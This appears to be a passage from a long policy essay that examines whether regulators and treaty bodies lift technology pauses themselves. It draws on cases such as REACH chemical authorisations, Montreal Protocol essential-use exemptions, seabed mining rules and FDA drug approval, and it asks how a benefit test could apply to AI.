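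This reform is evidence against the idea that a blocked technology stays blocked until outsiders intervene. European institutions replaced their own strict position with a more permissive one, partly on the advice of their own scientists. But they legislated for a class of plants without asking whether each one does good.

### Restraint without a committee

Besides nuclear power, Heninger studied two technologies that people held back even though the potential gains looked enormous. One is geoengineering, the subject of a 2023 AI Impacts study in the same *Resisted Technological Temptation* series. The study examines proposals to cool the planet by spraying tiny reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. It estimates a direct cost of $1–10 billion a year and a global benefit of $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Possible harms include changes in rainfall and damage to the ozone layer.

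No single body stopped geoengineering research. Publishing on the subject was taboo among scientists until the Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen did so in 2006. The number of papers then rose from one or two a year to more than 50 by 2009. Outdoor experiments were harder to carry out because most climate scientists opposed geoengineering, so governments seldom funded the work. Environmental groups also campaigned against the two experiments that researchers proposed after 2010, and neither took place. Large countries then had no evidence that spraying was safe, and opponents could cite this as a reason not to experiment.

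In 2010, governments that belong to the UN biodiversity treaty called for no geoengineering that might affect biodiversity until there was an adequate scientific basis for it, with an exception for small, controlled studies. This resembled a release condition, but the decision was not binding and appointed nobody to judge when the evidence was adequate. According to Geoengineering Monitor, which opposes the technology, Switzerland withdrew a UN resolution on the subject in 2024 after African and other governments urged a stricter line. Harvard University cancelled its planned outdoor experiment a few weeks later. In 2025, a British government agency announced funding for small outdoor experiments, and *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* (Talati, 2025) describes growing investment in the field. The restraint may therefore end without any committee lifting it.

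The third study concerns human challenge trials, in which researchers give volunteers an experimental vaccine and then deliberately infect them. In an ordinary trial, researchers must wait for participants to catch the disease, which can take years, while a challenge trial can finish in two months. In the United States, a review board must approve each challenge trial. AI Impacts argues in its 2023 study that these boards have little reason to hurry. They are criticized if a volunteer dies but get little credit if a vaccine arrives early, and researchers cannot appeal their decisions.

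AI Impacts estimates that challenge trials could have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by two months. The pandemic cost the United States $10–22 trillion over 25 months, so removing two average months would have saved $0.8–1.8 trillion and roughly 100,000 lives. A second method in the same study, which compares deaths before and after vaccination began, gives only 20,000 lives. Both estimates assume that researchers could have prepared the virus and the isolation wards by July 2020 and that factories could have supplied the vaccine sooner. Experts disputed how useful the trials would be. *Strategic and scientific contributions of human challenge trials for vaccine development* (Abo, Jamrozik and colleagues, 2023) describes an "intense and polarised" debate.

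Review boards slowed challenge trials but did not stop them. Researchers ran at least 60 between 1970 and 2018, and ran one for COVID-19 in Britain after regulators had approved several vaccines. Hanson could fairly cite the boards as evidence of excessive caution, but they are poor evidence that committees never give permission.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* argues that restraint can perpetuate itself. Builders normally learn to make a technology cheaper and safer by making more of it. When people stop using it, that learning stops, and the technology keeps looking too expensive or dangerous to permit. The group's biggest doubt is whether anyone was strongly tempted to pursue these technologies in the first place. Society would gain from cleaner air or an earlier vaccine, but a power company or drug maker could keep only part of that gain, and may have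 held back because the profit was too small.

*Paths Untaken* (2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas on Verfassungsblog, gives a much longer list. It includes weapons designed to spread radioactive dust, nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet forerunner of the internet and an American plan to put half a billion copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals. Governments started or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Some technologies stalled by mistake. For centuries, hardly anyone built mechanised sawmills in England because people wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them.

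Maas uses the list to argue that people can refrain from building powerful technologies more often than sceptics suppose. It shows that some supposedly inevitable technologies were not, but governments dropped some projects because of risk or treaty commitments and others because of cost or bureaucratic infighting. Maas acknowledges that these reasons are often hard to separate. The list also includes a 250-year Tokugawa ban on firearms, which Enomoto's evidence had already called into question. Because Maas was looking for technologies that people abandoned or delayed, the list is little help in estimating how often an authority stops a technology, studies it and then allows it.

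### The cases by outcome

| Case | Who stopped it, and on what authority | What reviewers found | What ended the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The authorised body lifted it** | | | |
| Mitochondrial donation, Britain | Parliament and the HFEA, by statute | Safe enough, and likely to help some patients | A vote in 2015 and a licence in 2017 |
| Boeing 737 MAX | National aviation regulators | Boeing had fixed the fault | The regulators' own orders |
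| Virus research, 2014–2017 | US funding agencies | Only a small part needed extra oversight | A new review procedure |
| **Mixed** | | | |
| Recombinant DNA | NIH, as funder | Most work was safe with precautions | NIH's revisions, under commercial pressure |
| GM crop approvals, EU, 1998–2004 | National governments, by blocking votes | No new general finding on safety | New labelling rules, during a trade dispute |
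| **Outside force ended or loosened it** | | | |
| Military firearms, Japan | The shogunate, by monopoly and licence | Nobody held a review | American warships in 1853 |
| Nuclear construction, US | The NRC, through costly rules and no formal pause | Whether each plant was safe | Congress and the president changed the rules in 2024–25, with unclear results |
| **It has not ended** | | | |
| Commercial whaling | The IWC, by a three-quarters vote | A formula could set safe catches | Nothing, though three countries hunt outside the limits |
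| GM crop cultivation, much of the EU | National governments, under a 2015 law | GM crops were not inherently riskier | Nothing |
| New nuclear plants, California | The state legislature | No approved way to dispose of waste | Nothing |
| Mitochondrial donation, US | Congress, by a yearly budget clause | Limited trials could be ethical | Nothing |
| Virus research, US, from 2025 | The president, by order | A new policy in 2026 set bans and reviews | Still in force in mid-November 2026 |
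| **Slowed or discouraged without a formal stop** | | | |
| Outdoor geoengineering tests | Scientists, funders and campaigners, with no single authority | Too few tests to tell | New funding may be ending it |
| Human challenge trials | Review boards, which must approve each trial | Varies by trial | Boards approve some trials |

A body lifted its own pause in about a fifth of the rows, but that share isn't a reliable estimate of how often this happens, because writers choose cases that are famous or that suit an argument. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* found its candidates by brainstorming, asking people and searching related work, and then picked promising ones. This method is sensible for learning how restraint works, but it can't show how common any outcome is. The group's wider list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, includes many cases the group has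 not investigated, such as airships, fracking and GM crops.

Long pauses are also easier to notice than short ones. Suppose governments begin eleven pauses every year, ten lasting one year and one lasting fifty. After fifty years, a list of the pauses in force on a given day would include ten short ones and fifty long ones. Long pauses would make up five-sixths of the list, even though ten out of every eleven pauses end within a year. Most of the short ones would leave little record beyond a notice in an official journal.

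Other errors run in the opposite direction. Maas points out that people tend to forget technologies that nobody built, so a block that succeeded early enough may leave no trace. Nobody knows which error is larger. The total also depends on how one divides the cases. The EU's treatment of GM crops takes up two rows, but it could be counted as one case or as one for each country. Some pauses now in force may still end by decision.

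To estimate a rate, a researcher would have to list every pause that certain legislatures and agencies adopted over a given period, before looking at their outcomes, and then follow each one to its end. Hanson, Barnett and Maas argue from examples instead.

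## Bodies that permit a use only if it does enough good

Counting pauses could miss institutions that routinely do what Hanson describes. Several laws forbid something in advance and let officials allow a particular use only if they judge that it does enough good. Drug regulators weigh benefits against risks, as does the American review panel for virus research. Some less familiar bodies, including one that covers the whole world, apply stricter tests.

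### Dangerous chemicals in Europe

Under REACH, the European Union's main chemicals law, officials can list a substance if, for example, it causes cancer or builds up in the body. Each listed substance has a "sunset date", after which a company needs an authorisation to use it.

A company can get an authorisation by showing that it keeps exposure below a safe level. For many carcinogens, nobody can identify a safe level. REACHonline's *Article 60* then requires the company to prove that "socio-economic benefits outweigh the risk to human health or the environment" and that no suitable alternative exists. An alternative is suitable only if it would reduce the overall risk and the company could afford the switch and carry it out technically.

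Two committees at the European Chemicals Agency give opinions, one on risk and one on economics. The European Commission then drafts a decision, and member states' representatives vote on it. Every authorisation has a review date, and the holder must keep exposure as low as is technically and practically possible.

Suppose a plating works wants to keep using chromium(VI), a carcinogenic form of chromium, for 12 years, exposing 50 people to an average of 0.5 micrograms per cubic metre of air. The agency's risk committee assumes that 40 working years at one microgram per cubic metre would give 4 workers in 1,000 lung cancer. The expected number of cancers is 50 × 0.004 × 0.5 × 12/40, or 0.03. If preventing one cancer is worth €5 million, the expected harm is €150,000. Closing the line would cost the company €2 million, far more than the expected harm, so its application would pass. But if a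 rival with better ventilation would pick up nearly all of its orders, society might lose only €100,000 from the closure. The application would then fail because the expected harm would exceed that loss.

The result therefore depends heavily on whose benefits officials count. The environmental law group ClientEarth makes this point in *Socio-economic assessment and REACH authorisation* and argues that the official guidance has encouraged poor analysis. Companies write the first version of the analysis, as the campaign group ChemSec notes in *Lost at SEA*.

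The agency's economic committee has sometimes accepted weak evidence of benefits. Three recyclers wanted to keep using old PVC plastic that contained DEHP, a softener that can harm fertility. According to a 2019 court judgment on the legal database BAILII, the risk committee did not think the recyclers had shown that they adequately controlled the danger to workers. The economic committee found gaps in their account of the benefits, but still concluded that the Commission could grant the authorisation.

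The courts have been stricter about alternatives. In 2016 the Commission authorised a company to sell lead chromate pigments, which are used in yellow road markings. Sweden sued, and in 2019 the EU's General Court annulled the authorisation. The court held that the applicant has to show that no suitable alternative exists, and that the Commission can't authorise a use while real doubt remains. The Commission later refused the application.

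Refusals like this are rare. The European Commission's running list, *REACH Authorisation Decisions* (2026), contains far more grants than refusals. The trade news service CDX names the lead chromates and some uses of chromium trioxide as cases where companies withdrew their applications or the Commission refused them. The Commission can also grant only part of an application, as it did in February for an Italian company's request to use chromium trioxide (European Commission, 2026).

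Counting refusals understates the effect of the law, because many companies never apply. Doyle (2025) reports in *Authorisation and Restrictions* that companies had applied for 585 uses by June 2025, but had submitted no applications for 27 of the 59 listed substances. Some companies had presumably found substitutes, and others may have moved production abroad or given up the product. Umweltbundesamt's *Advancing REACH* (2021), a study for the German environment ministry, concluded that the system generally achieves its aims.

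The main weakness of the EU process is delay. The Commission has three months to draft a decision once it has the committees' opinions. In 2024 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found that the Commission took 14.5 months on average. The Commission denied that it was being lenient towards companies and blamed its workload. It had handled 10 to 20 decisions a year around 2014 and prepared more than 90 in 2024, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission will be more transparent in its decisions*.

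Most of the extra work came from chromium(VI). Suppliers had obtained joint authorisations that covered many of their customers, but after a court ruled against this arrangement, the customers began to apply individually. ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases Five-Year Operation Report on REACH and CLP Regulations* reports about 230 applications in five years, nearly 90% of them for chromium(VI). The agency has since proposed a general restriction on chromium(VI) compounds, which would replace many of the individual decisions.

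A company that applied at least 18 months before the cut-off date may keep using the substance until the Commission decides, however long that takes, so delay favours the applicant. ClientEarth objects that workers and the environment remain exposed in the meantime. Under the American suspension of virus research, by contrast, researchers have to wait while officials fall behind.

REACH is fairly strong evidence against the idea that a body with the power to block will nearly always use it. The Commission can refuse and has to find a benefit before it approves a use, but it usually approves. However, it mostly judges things that companies already do, while Hanson was writing about changes that had not happened yet. These companies have factories, customers and years of accounts, so officials can estimate what society would lose if they refused.

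### Essential uses of ozone-destroying chemicals

Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries stopped making most of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations has joined the treaty. It lets the parties exempt uses that they agree are essential (Centre for International Law, *1987 Montreal Protocol*, 1987). They set the criteria for essential uses in 1992 (UN Environment Programme, *Decision IV/25*).

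A use qualifies only if it is necessary for health or safety, or "critical for the functioning of society", which includes cultural and intellectual life. It must also have no feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment. Even then, the parties may allow new production only if users have taken every economically feasible step to reduce the amount they need, and if existing or recycled stocks are not enough.

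Only a government can make the request, so a company must first persuade its own. For most of the chemicals, the request is due nine months before the annual meeting of the parties. A panel of technical experts checks the need, the quantity and the alternatives, and reports at least three months before the meeting. The parties nearly always decide by consensus, though their rules allow a two-thirds vote. If they don't approve the request, production remains illegal. In 1993 they approved none of the requests for new halon, a gas used in fire extinguishers, because recycled stocks could meet the need.

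Russia's space industry had more success. It used the solvent CFC-113 to clean rocket parts such as guidance instruments, where a trace of grease can cause a failure. Russia asked for an exemption, and after the experts reviewed its search for substitutes, the parties allowed 150 tonnes for 2007. Russia had to apply again each year, and the amount fell as engineers replaced the solvent in one process after another. At UNEP's *Twenty-Fourth Meeting of the Parties* in 2012, governments approved 95 tonnes for the following year. The last exemption was for 75 tonnes in 2015.

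The parties to the Montreal Protocol are a worldwide body that keeps a technology stopped except for particular uses it finds valuable enough to society. Like the Commission, they were deciding which old uses could continue, and every exemption was supposed to end. The panel must also consider in its regular reports which uses no longer qualify. Deciding whether an old use can continue is easier than deciding whether something new should begin, because a mistake about a solvent lasts only until the next annual decision.

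### Radiation and modified organisms

The International Commission on Radiological Protection, an independent body whose advice most countries follow, holds that any decision that changes people's exposure to radiation "should do more good than harm". Specialists call this principle justification. It comes before the question of how to keep doses low, so a pointless use of radiation is unacceptable even if the dose is tiny. European law, for example, bans adding radioactive material to toys and cosmetics.

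Britain wrote the principle into regulations in 2004. Nobody may start a new class of practice involving radiation until the responsible minister has found that its economic, social or other benefits justify the harm it may do to health. In 2008 the nuclear industry's trade association applied for such a finding for two new reactor designs. Chris Huhne, the energy secretary, had earlier campaigned against nuclear power, but in 2010 he concluded that the benefits of secure, low-carbon electricity outweighed a small risk to health. Parliament approved both decisions that November. The reactors still needed planning permission and a separate safety approval.

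This is one of the better counterexamples to Hanson, and it comes from the industry he considers the classic case of blocking. An official who had the power to refuse a large technology judged it beneficial and allowed it. But the minister was deciding only on a new type of reactor, and already knew roughly what reactors were good for because Britain had produced nuclear electricity since 1956.

Under Norway's Gene Technology Act of 1993, releasing a genetically modified organism is illegal without government approval. The government may approve a release only if it poses no risk of harm to health or the environment. Officials must also give considerable weight to whether the release will benefit society and promote sustainable development. Regulations under the act break this down into whether the product is needed, whether it would help solve a social problem, and whether it is much better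 than products already on the market.

Norway has allowed imports of carnations genetically modified to change their colour, but has never approved a genetically modified crop for farming or food. Hanson could fairly cite this as an example of a benefit test that blocks nearly everything, though the record isn't enough to tell how much of this is due to the test. Norway is a small market with wary consumers, so companies have had little reason to apply, and the EU, which has no test of social benefit, has also grown very few such crops.

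### Treaties with a clause for reopening

Some treaties ban an activity but describe how governments could later allow it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions, including peaceful ones, which the United States and the Soviet Union had used to dig craters, stimulate gas fields and put out burning wells. Under Article VIII, if any party asks, a conference held ten years after the treaty enters into force must consider allowing peaceful explosions underground. The parties would have to agree by consensus and then adopt an amendment that ruled out any military benefit.

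The last condition is almost impossible to meet, because engineers who test a device for digging a harbour learn much that would help them build a bomb. The ten-year period hasn't started either, because the treaty can't enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it. Nine of them, including the United States, Russia and China, either haven't ratified it or have withdrawn their ratification.

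In 1988, governments agreed on a convention that would have created a body to permit mining in Antarctica. Its commission could have opened an area to mining only by consensus. Australia and France decided in 1989 that they preferred a ban, and the convention never took effect. The Madrid Protocol of 1991 banned mining instead.

This ban has no expiry date, although people often say it ends in 2048. Until 2048, the countries with a vote on Antarctic matters can change the protocol only if all of them agree. From then on, any of them may call a conference under Article 25. The conference can adopt a change by a majority that includes three-quarters of the 26 countries that had a vote in 1991, and all 26 must then ratify it. In addition, the mining ban must continue until a binding legal regime is in force with an agreed way to determine whether mining is acceptable, so governments would have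 to set up a permitting body before they could lift the ban.

Each of the 26 therefore has a veto. But if a change that the conference adopted has not entered into force after three years, Article 25 lets any party give notice and leave the protocol two years later. A country that refuses a popular change risks losing the whole agreement, which gives it a reason to compromise. The same provision weakens the ban if a powerful country wants to mine.

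The International Seabed Authority is much further along. Under the UN law of the sea, it controls mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters "for the benefit of humankind as a whole". Companies want to mine nodules, potato-sized lumps of rock that contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. An applicant must submit an environmental assessment. The Authority's expert commission reviews the mining plan, and its 36-country Council decides whether to approve it.

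The default rule favours mining. Under the *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (Centre for International Law, 1994), the Council must approve a plan that the commission recommends unless two-thirds of the members who vote reject it, including a majority in each of the Council's interest groups. If the Council doesn't act within a set time, normally 60 days, the plan counts as approved. A country can also demand that the Council finish the mining rules within two years. If the Council misses that deadline, it must still consider applications and can approve them provisionally. The Pacific island state of Nauru made this demand in 2021, and the deadline passed in July 2023.

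Even so, no commercial mining has begun. In July 2026, after 12 years of work, the Council again failed to finish the rules, and it will resume in March 2027, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026). By the end of July, 46 countries wanted a moratorium or precautionary pause. Governments have not settled how to share the proceeds, compensate countries that mine the same metals on land, or put a price on environmental damage. An observer quoted in Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) asked how anyone could quantify what is not yet known.

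The uncertainty is also slowing research that might reduce it. The chair of the expert commission told the Council that many companies were spending much less on exploration than planned and blamed the lack of mining rules. Some of that money would have paid for studies of deep-sea life, so a body that waits for evidence can discourage companies from collecting it.

The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, is no longer waiting for the Authority. In 2025 its American subsidiary applied for permits under a 1980 law of the United States, which never joined the law of the sea convention. The applications cover many of the areas that the company's other subsidiaries explore under contracts with the Authority. The US ocean agency certified the exploration application, and conservation groups sued on September 30, 2026. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting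 of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) says the agency had not let the public see the relevant studies. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reports that the company expected a decision on its licence and permit by mid-December.

A US permit would end the pause from outside while the authorised body was still drafting its rules, as Hanson would predict. The United States would still have some obligations. *The plume carries no flag* (Mathlouthi, 2026) argues that customary law requires even a country outside the convention to prevent pollution and assess environmental effects in advance. Mining stirs up plumes of sediment that drift well beyond the licensed area, so one country's permit would affect seabed that the other countries had agreed to leave alone.

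| Rule | What someone must show | Who must show it | Who decides | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REACH, Article 60(4) | Benefits outweigh risks, with no suitable alternative | The company | The European Commission, after a vote by member states | Use continues, if the company applied in time |
| Montreal Protocol, Decision IV/25 | The use is necessary for health, safety or society, with no alternative | The government that asks | The parties | Production stays illegal |
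| Radiation rules, Britain | Benefits justify the harm to health | The applicant | A minister | The new practice stays illegal |
| Gene Technology Act, Norway | No risk of harm, with weight given to social benefit | The applicant | The government | The release stays illegal |
| Test-ban treaty, Article VIII | Peaceful explosions would bring no military benefit | The countries that want them | The parties, by consensus | The ban continues |
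| Madrid Protocol, Article 25 | A binding way to judge mining is in force | The countries that want mining | The parties, with 26 vetoes | The ban continues, but countries may be able to leave |
| Seabed mining, 1994 agreement | The plan meets the rules and its environmental effects are acceptable | The company and the country that sponsors it | The Council, on expert advice | A recommended plan counts as approved |

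### Judging a general-purpose technology

Bodies that test for benefit are therefore fairly common, and some of them approve most requests. But none has worldwide authority over the development of a general-purpose technology. The Montreal Protocol gives its parties worldwide authority over a list of chemicals, and British ministers have judged reactor designs for use in Britain only. The Seabed Authority is supposed to decide on everyone's behalf about seabed mining, which nobody has tried at scale, but it hasn't yet agreed on how to decide.

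The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg popularised the term "general-purpose technology" in a 1995 paper. It means a technology that spreads through much of the economy, keeps improving, and leads the industries that use it to make their own inventions. Steam engines, electricity and computers are the usual examples, and many economists expect AI to join them. Most of the benefit comes from inventions that other people have yet to make. A committee on electricity in 1880 could have estimated the value of better lighting, but it could hardly have estimated the value of the refrigerator or the radio.

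Even good forecasts of the inventions would leave the timing of their benefits uncertain. The economic historian Paul David showed in 1990 that American factories gained little from electric motors for about four decades. Owners at first just replaced the steam engine with one large motor. Productivity rose quickly only in the 1920s, once they had rebuilt their factories around many small motors. A committee reviewing the evidence in 1900 might reasonably have found the benefits disappointing.

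The question about alternatives, which is central to decisions under REACH and the Montreal Protocol, is no easier to answer. Rocket engineers can test whether another solvent removes the grease, but an AI model has no single substitute. Without the model, one person might use a search engine, another might hire a lawyer, and a third would get no help. The committee would have to make a separate comparison for each of them.

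A body that rules on development also cannot separate the good uses from the bad ones. The Commission can authorise chromium plating for aircraft parts and refuse it for bathroom taps. But a model that can help a chemist design a medicine may also help someone else design a poison, and both abilities come from the same training run. A regulator could allow the training and then restrict what customers do with the model, but those restrictions would fail if someone stole the model or published it. Peaceful nuclear explosions present the same difficulty, which is why the test-ban treaty's condition for permitting them is nearly impossible to meet.

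A small chance of catastrophe can also outweigh everything else in the calculation. If the loss from a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as large as the benefit of a technology, the expected benefit exceeds the expected loss only if the chance of catastrophe is below about one in a thousand. Officials can estimate the risk from chromium using decades of records on exposed workers, but experts disagree widely about the chance of a catastrophe from AI. A committee's verdict on AI would depend almost entirely on which experts it believed, and a better estimate of the benefits would rarely change it.

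Governments make sweeping judgements without measuring everything first. Parliaments decide to build railway networks or join trading blocs, and the British Parliament voted on mitochondrial donation on evidence that could not settle every doubt. A legislature could judge AI in the same way, but its decision would rest largely on values, so waiting for more evidence might not bring its members closer to agreement. There is also no world parliament to vote, and countries that disagree about the value of whales or seabed nodules are unlikely to agree about AI.

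A body could also divide the technology into pieces and apply a benefit test to narrow systems, such as one that designs proteins, because their developers can name the use and the alternatives. The chromium backlog suggests that this would work only for a limited number of decisions. Companies using mainly one metal overloaded the Commission, and a general model could have thousands of uses, with new ones every week.

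For general systems, a permitting body might ask only whether the model is safe enough, and let people decide whether to use it. Most licensing works this way, and it would spare the body its hardest judgement, which is whether the model does enough good. But the body would then have no grounds to refuse a model that was safe to run and put a large part of the population out of work.

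## How the US drug regulator errs, and what changed its errors

American drug law at first required only that a product be safe. Since 1962, nobody may sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has found it both safe and effective. The FDA approves about fifty new drugs in a typical recent year, so for single products it regularly does what Hanson says committees don't do. Economists have measured the FDA's mistakes for half a century, and Congress has changed the agency's rules in ways that changed those mistakes.

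### What the 1962 law required

A 1938 law required companies to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe. A company could start selling the drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected, and the FDA could extend that period to 180 days. In September 1960, an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular abroad. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired reviewer, thought the evidence was weak and refused to approve the drug, despite heavy pressure from the company. By late 1961, foreign health officials had linked the drug to babies born with severely malformed limbs.

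Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the market under the existing law. But the company had distributed it to nearly 20,000 Americans as an experimental drug, and the FDA later identified 17 cases of birth defects, according to FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*. Congress responded in 1962 by giving the FDA power over human trials and requiring "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that a drug works. In such a study, researchers compare patients who take the drug with similar patients who don't, so that they don't credit the drug with recoveries that would have happened anyway.

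The 1962 law also kept a drug off the market until the FDA approved it, whereas previously the drug could go on sale if the FDA did nothing.

A company has to prove that its drug does what the label claims, but not that it is better than older drugs or worth the price. Almost every powerful drug harms somebody, so officials also have to weigh the drug's effect against the harm. David Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977), quotes an FDA lawyer who said that thalidomide would be on the market if it cured leukaemia. The FDA approved thalidomide for a complication of leprosy in 1998 and for a blood cancer in 2006, with strict rules to keep pregnant women from taking it.

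### Why officials might approve too little

The FDA can err by approving a bad drug, or by refusing or delaying a good one. Newspapers can find the victims of a bad drug, and Congress can ask who signed the approval. When the FDA delays a good heart drug, some patients die of heart disease, and their families never learn that a drug might have saved them. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), published by the free-market education group FEE, says these patients lie in an "invisible graveyard". An official who wants to avoid blame therefore has reason to wait.

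Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, made the same complaint. He said the agency could not find one congressional hearing into its failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticising approvals were too frequent to count. Seidman also heard from FDA staff about an official who could block heart drugs, distrusted drug companies and thought there were enough drugs already. The FDA approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972.

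The consumer advocate Ralph Nader believed the FDA faced the opposite pressure, because drug companies deal with it constantly and consumer groups are much weaker. Both pressures exist, so we can't tell from incentives alone which mistake the FDA makes more often or which does more harm.

### Peltzman's estimate of the cost

The best-known attempt to measure the cost is the economist Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), in which he counted drugs made from a compound that nobody had sold before. Companies introduced 41.5 of these a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

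The 1962 law was not the only possible cause, so Peltzman fitted an equation to the years before it, predicting the number of new drugs from the number of prescriptions, spending on doctors and the stock of drugs already available. For the years after 1962, the equation predicted about 41 new drugs a year, 25 more than actually appeared. Peltzman attributed the entire shortfall to the law.

Losing those drugs would not matter if they were useless. Peltzman reasoned that doctors fooled by a useless drug would learn from experience and stop prescribing it. But drugs introduced just before the law had about 8% of prescriptions in their categories after one year and about the same share after four. Peltzman concluded that patients had wasted little money on useless drugs and that the law had mainly deprived them of useful ones. He put the net loss at $330–400 million a year, comparable to a 5–10%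 tax on prescriptions. This figure leaves out any effect on safety, which he studied separately.

There is good reason to doubt that doctors learned as well as Peltzman assumed. After 1962 the FDA reviewed the drugs it had approved for safety alone, about 4,000 of which were still on the market. It eventually judged about a third of the drugs from that period ineffective, and it often had to fight their makers in court. Years of experience with these drugs had not driven them off the market. This conflicts less with Peltzman's result than it seems to, because he mostly studied new compounds, while medical experts were especially critical of products that combined old ones.

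Peltzman's equation also counts the effects of everything else that changed after 1962 as effects of the law. Thalidomide had frightened doctors and companies, better safety science had made testing more expensive, and researchers may have used up the easy discoveries. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) compared the United States with Britain to separate the law's effect from these other causes. British companies had the same science and had seen the same disaster, but the British government did not tighten its rules as much in the 1960s.

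The number of new drugs discovered per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States between 1960–61 and 1966–70, and about threefold in Britain. Grabowski and colleagues used this difference and several statistical checks to estimate that the American rules had multiplied the cost of each new drug by 1.8 to 2.3. Regulation was therefore a major cause of the slowdown, but Peltzman was probably wrong to treat it as the only one.

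At a Senate hearing in 1973, Senator Gaylord Nelson challenged Peltzman to name one important drug that Americans were missing. Peltzman named two British heart drugs, practolol and oxprenolol. Practolol turned out to damage some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use in 1975. But the pharmacologist William Wardell, who compared the two countries drug by drug, concluded that Britain had gained more from early access than it had lost to side effects.

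The FDA told Nelson's committee that Americans were missing nothing of value. In 1974 the head of its drugs bureau retracted that claim, and Wardell testified that the agency had improved markedly. The FDA had begun removing bottlenecks in 1970, after its managers became convinced that heart drugs were arriving late. It reduced this error without a change in the law, partly because outsiders had documented it in terms the agency's scientists accepted.

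Economists still disagree about Peltzman's result. *The Political Demand for FDA's New Drug Approval Process* argues that without a regulator, companies running cheap, poor trials would drive out those running good ones, because buyers can't easily tell the difference. If so, Peltzman compared regulation with a market that worked better than a real one would. Casey Mulligan's *Peltzman Revisited* finds that faster approval of the COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 brought unprecedented net benefits. The FDA authorised the first of them three weeks after the company applied, when newspapers were reporting the daily death toll and the harm from delay was hard to overlook.

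### How strict approval should be for each disease

The FDA typically wants a drug trial to have at most a 2.5% chance of passing a useless drug by luck. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated the limit that would do patients the least total harm for each of 25 of the deadliest diseases. They arrived at 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer, which most patients live with for years. The full calculation is in an earlier version, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015).

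The calculation starts with the severity of the disease. Severity is the number of deaths plus the years people live with disability (weighted by how bad the disability is), divided by the number of people who have the disease or died of it. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. The side effects of medical treatment score 0.07 on the same scale. Rejecting a good drug for pancreatic cancer therefore does about ten times as much harm per patient as approving a useless one. For prostate cancer, the ratio is about 0.7.

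Each trial produces a score. Useless drugs score zero on average, and drugs that work score some higher average, *m*, which grows with the size of the trial. Luck spreads the scores around both averages with a standard deviation of 1. If *R* is the harm from rejecting a good drug divided by the harm from approving a useless one, and the drug is as likely to work as not, the best pass mark is

pass mark = *m*/2 − ln(*R*)/*m*

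When the two mistakes are equally harmful, ln(*R*) is zero and the pass mark is halfway between the averages. When rejecting a good drug is worse, the pass mark falls.

| | Pancreatic cancer | Prostate cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Harm ratio, *R* | About 10 | About 0.7 |
| Patients in each half of the trial | 1,027 | 2,414 |
| Average score of a drug that works, *m* | 2.83 | 4.34 |
| Halfway point, *m*/2 | 1.42 | 2.17 |
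| Adjustment for the harm ratio | −0.83 | +0.08 |
| Pass mark | 0.59 | 2.25 |
| Chance that a useless drug passes | 27.9% | 1.2% |

The usual pass mark is 1.96 for both diseases. By this calculation, the FDA is much too strict about drugs for pancreatic cancer and slightly too lenient about drugs for prostate cancer. The FDA has often asked for two successful trials, which is even stricter because a useless drug would pass both only about once in 1,600 tries.

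The percentages depend heavily on the assumptions. Montazerhodjat and Lo report that if a pancreatic cancer drug had a 60% chance of working instead of 50%, the best rule would let useless drugs pass 51.2% of the time. They also assume that side effects are equally bad for every drug, and don't consider that an easier test would encourage companies to submit weaker drugs. The calculation is more convincing as an argument that one pass mark can't suit every disease than as a source of exact percentages.

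The FDA has moved only partway towards this approach. In January 2026 it published draft guidance on Bayesian statistics, which combine a trial's results with what researchers knew beforehand. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, expresses disappointment that the first method the agency proposes still starts from the chance that a useless drug passes its trial.

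### Protests, fees and deadlines

In the 1980s, people with AIDS drew attention to the patients harmed by delays in drug approval. In October 1988, about a thousand protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters and demanded faster access to experimental drugs. The FDA relaxed its procedures for life-threatening diseases that month. In 1992 it created "accelerated approval", which lets a company sell a drug based on an early sign of benefit, such as a change in a blood test, while it runs further trials to check whether patients actually benefit.

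In 1992 Congress also passed a law that made drug companies pay fees to fund the FDA's reviews. In return, the FDA agreed to decide on most standard applications within 12 months and on the most urgent within six. Congress shortened the standard deadline to ten months when it renewed the law in 1997, Harvard Magazine reports. The fees lapse unless Congress renews them every five years, so the FDA has a strong reason to meet its deadlines. But it can meet them by refusing a drug or asking for more evidence. The law also left the default rule unchanged, so a drug stays off the market if the FDA misses its deadline.

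Grabowski and colleagues estimated that average approval times rose from seven months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967. Congress's auditors reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. The fees paid for many more reviewers, so the deadlines alone don't explain the faster reviews.

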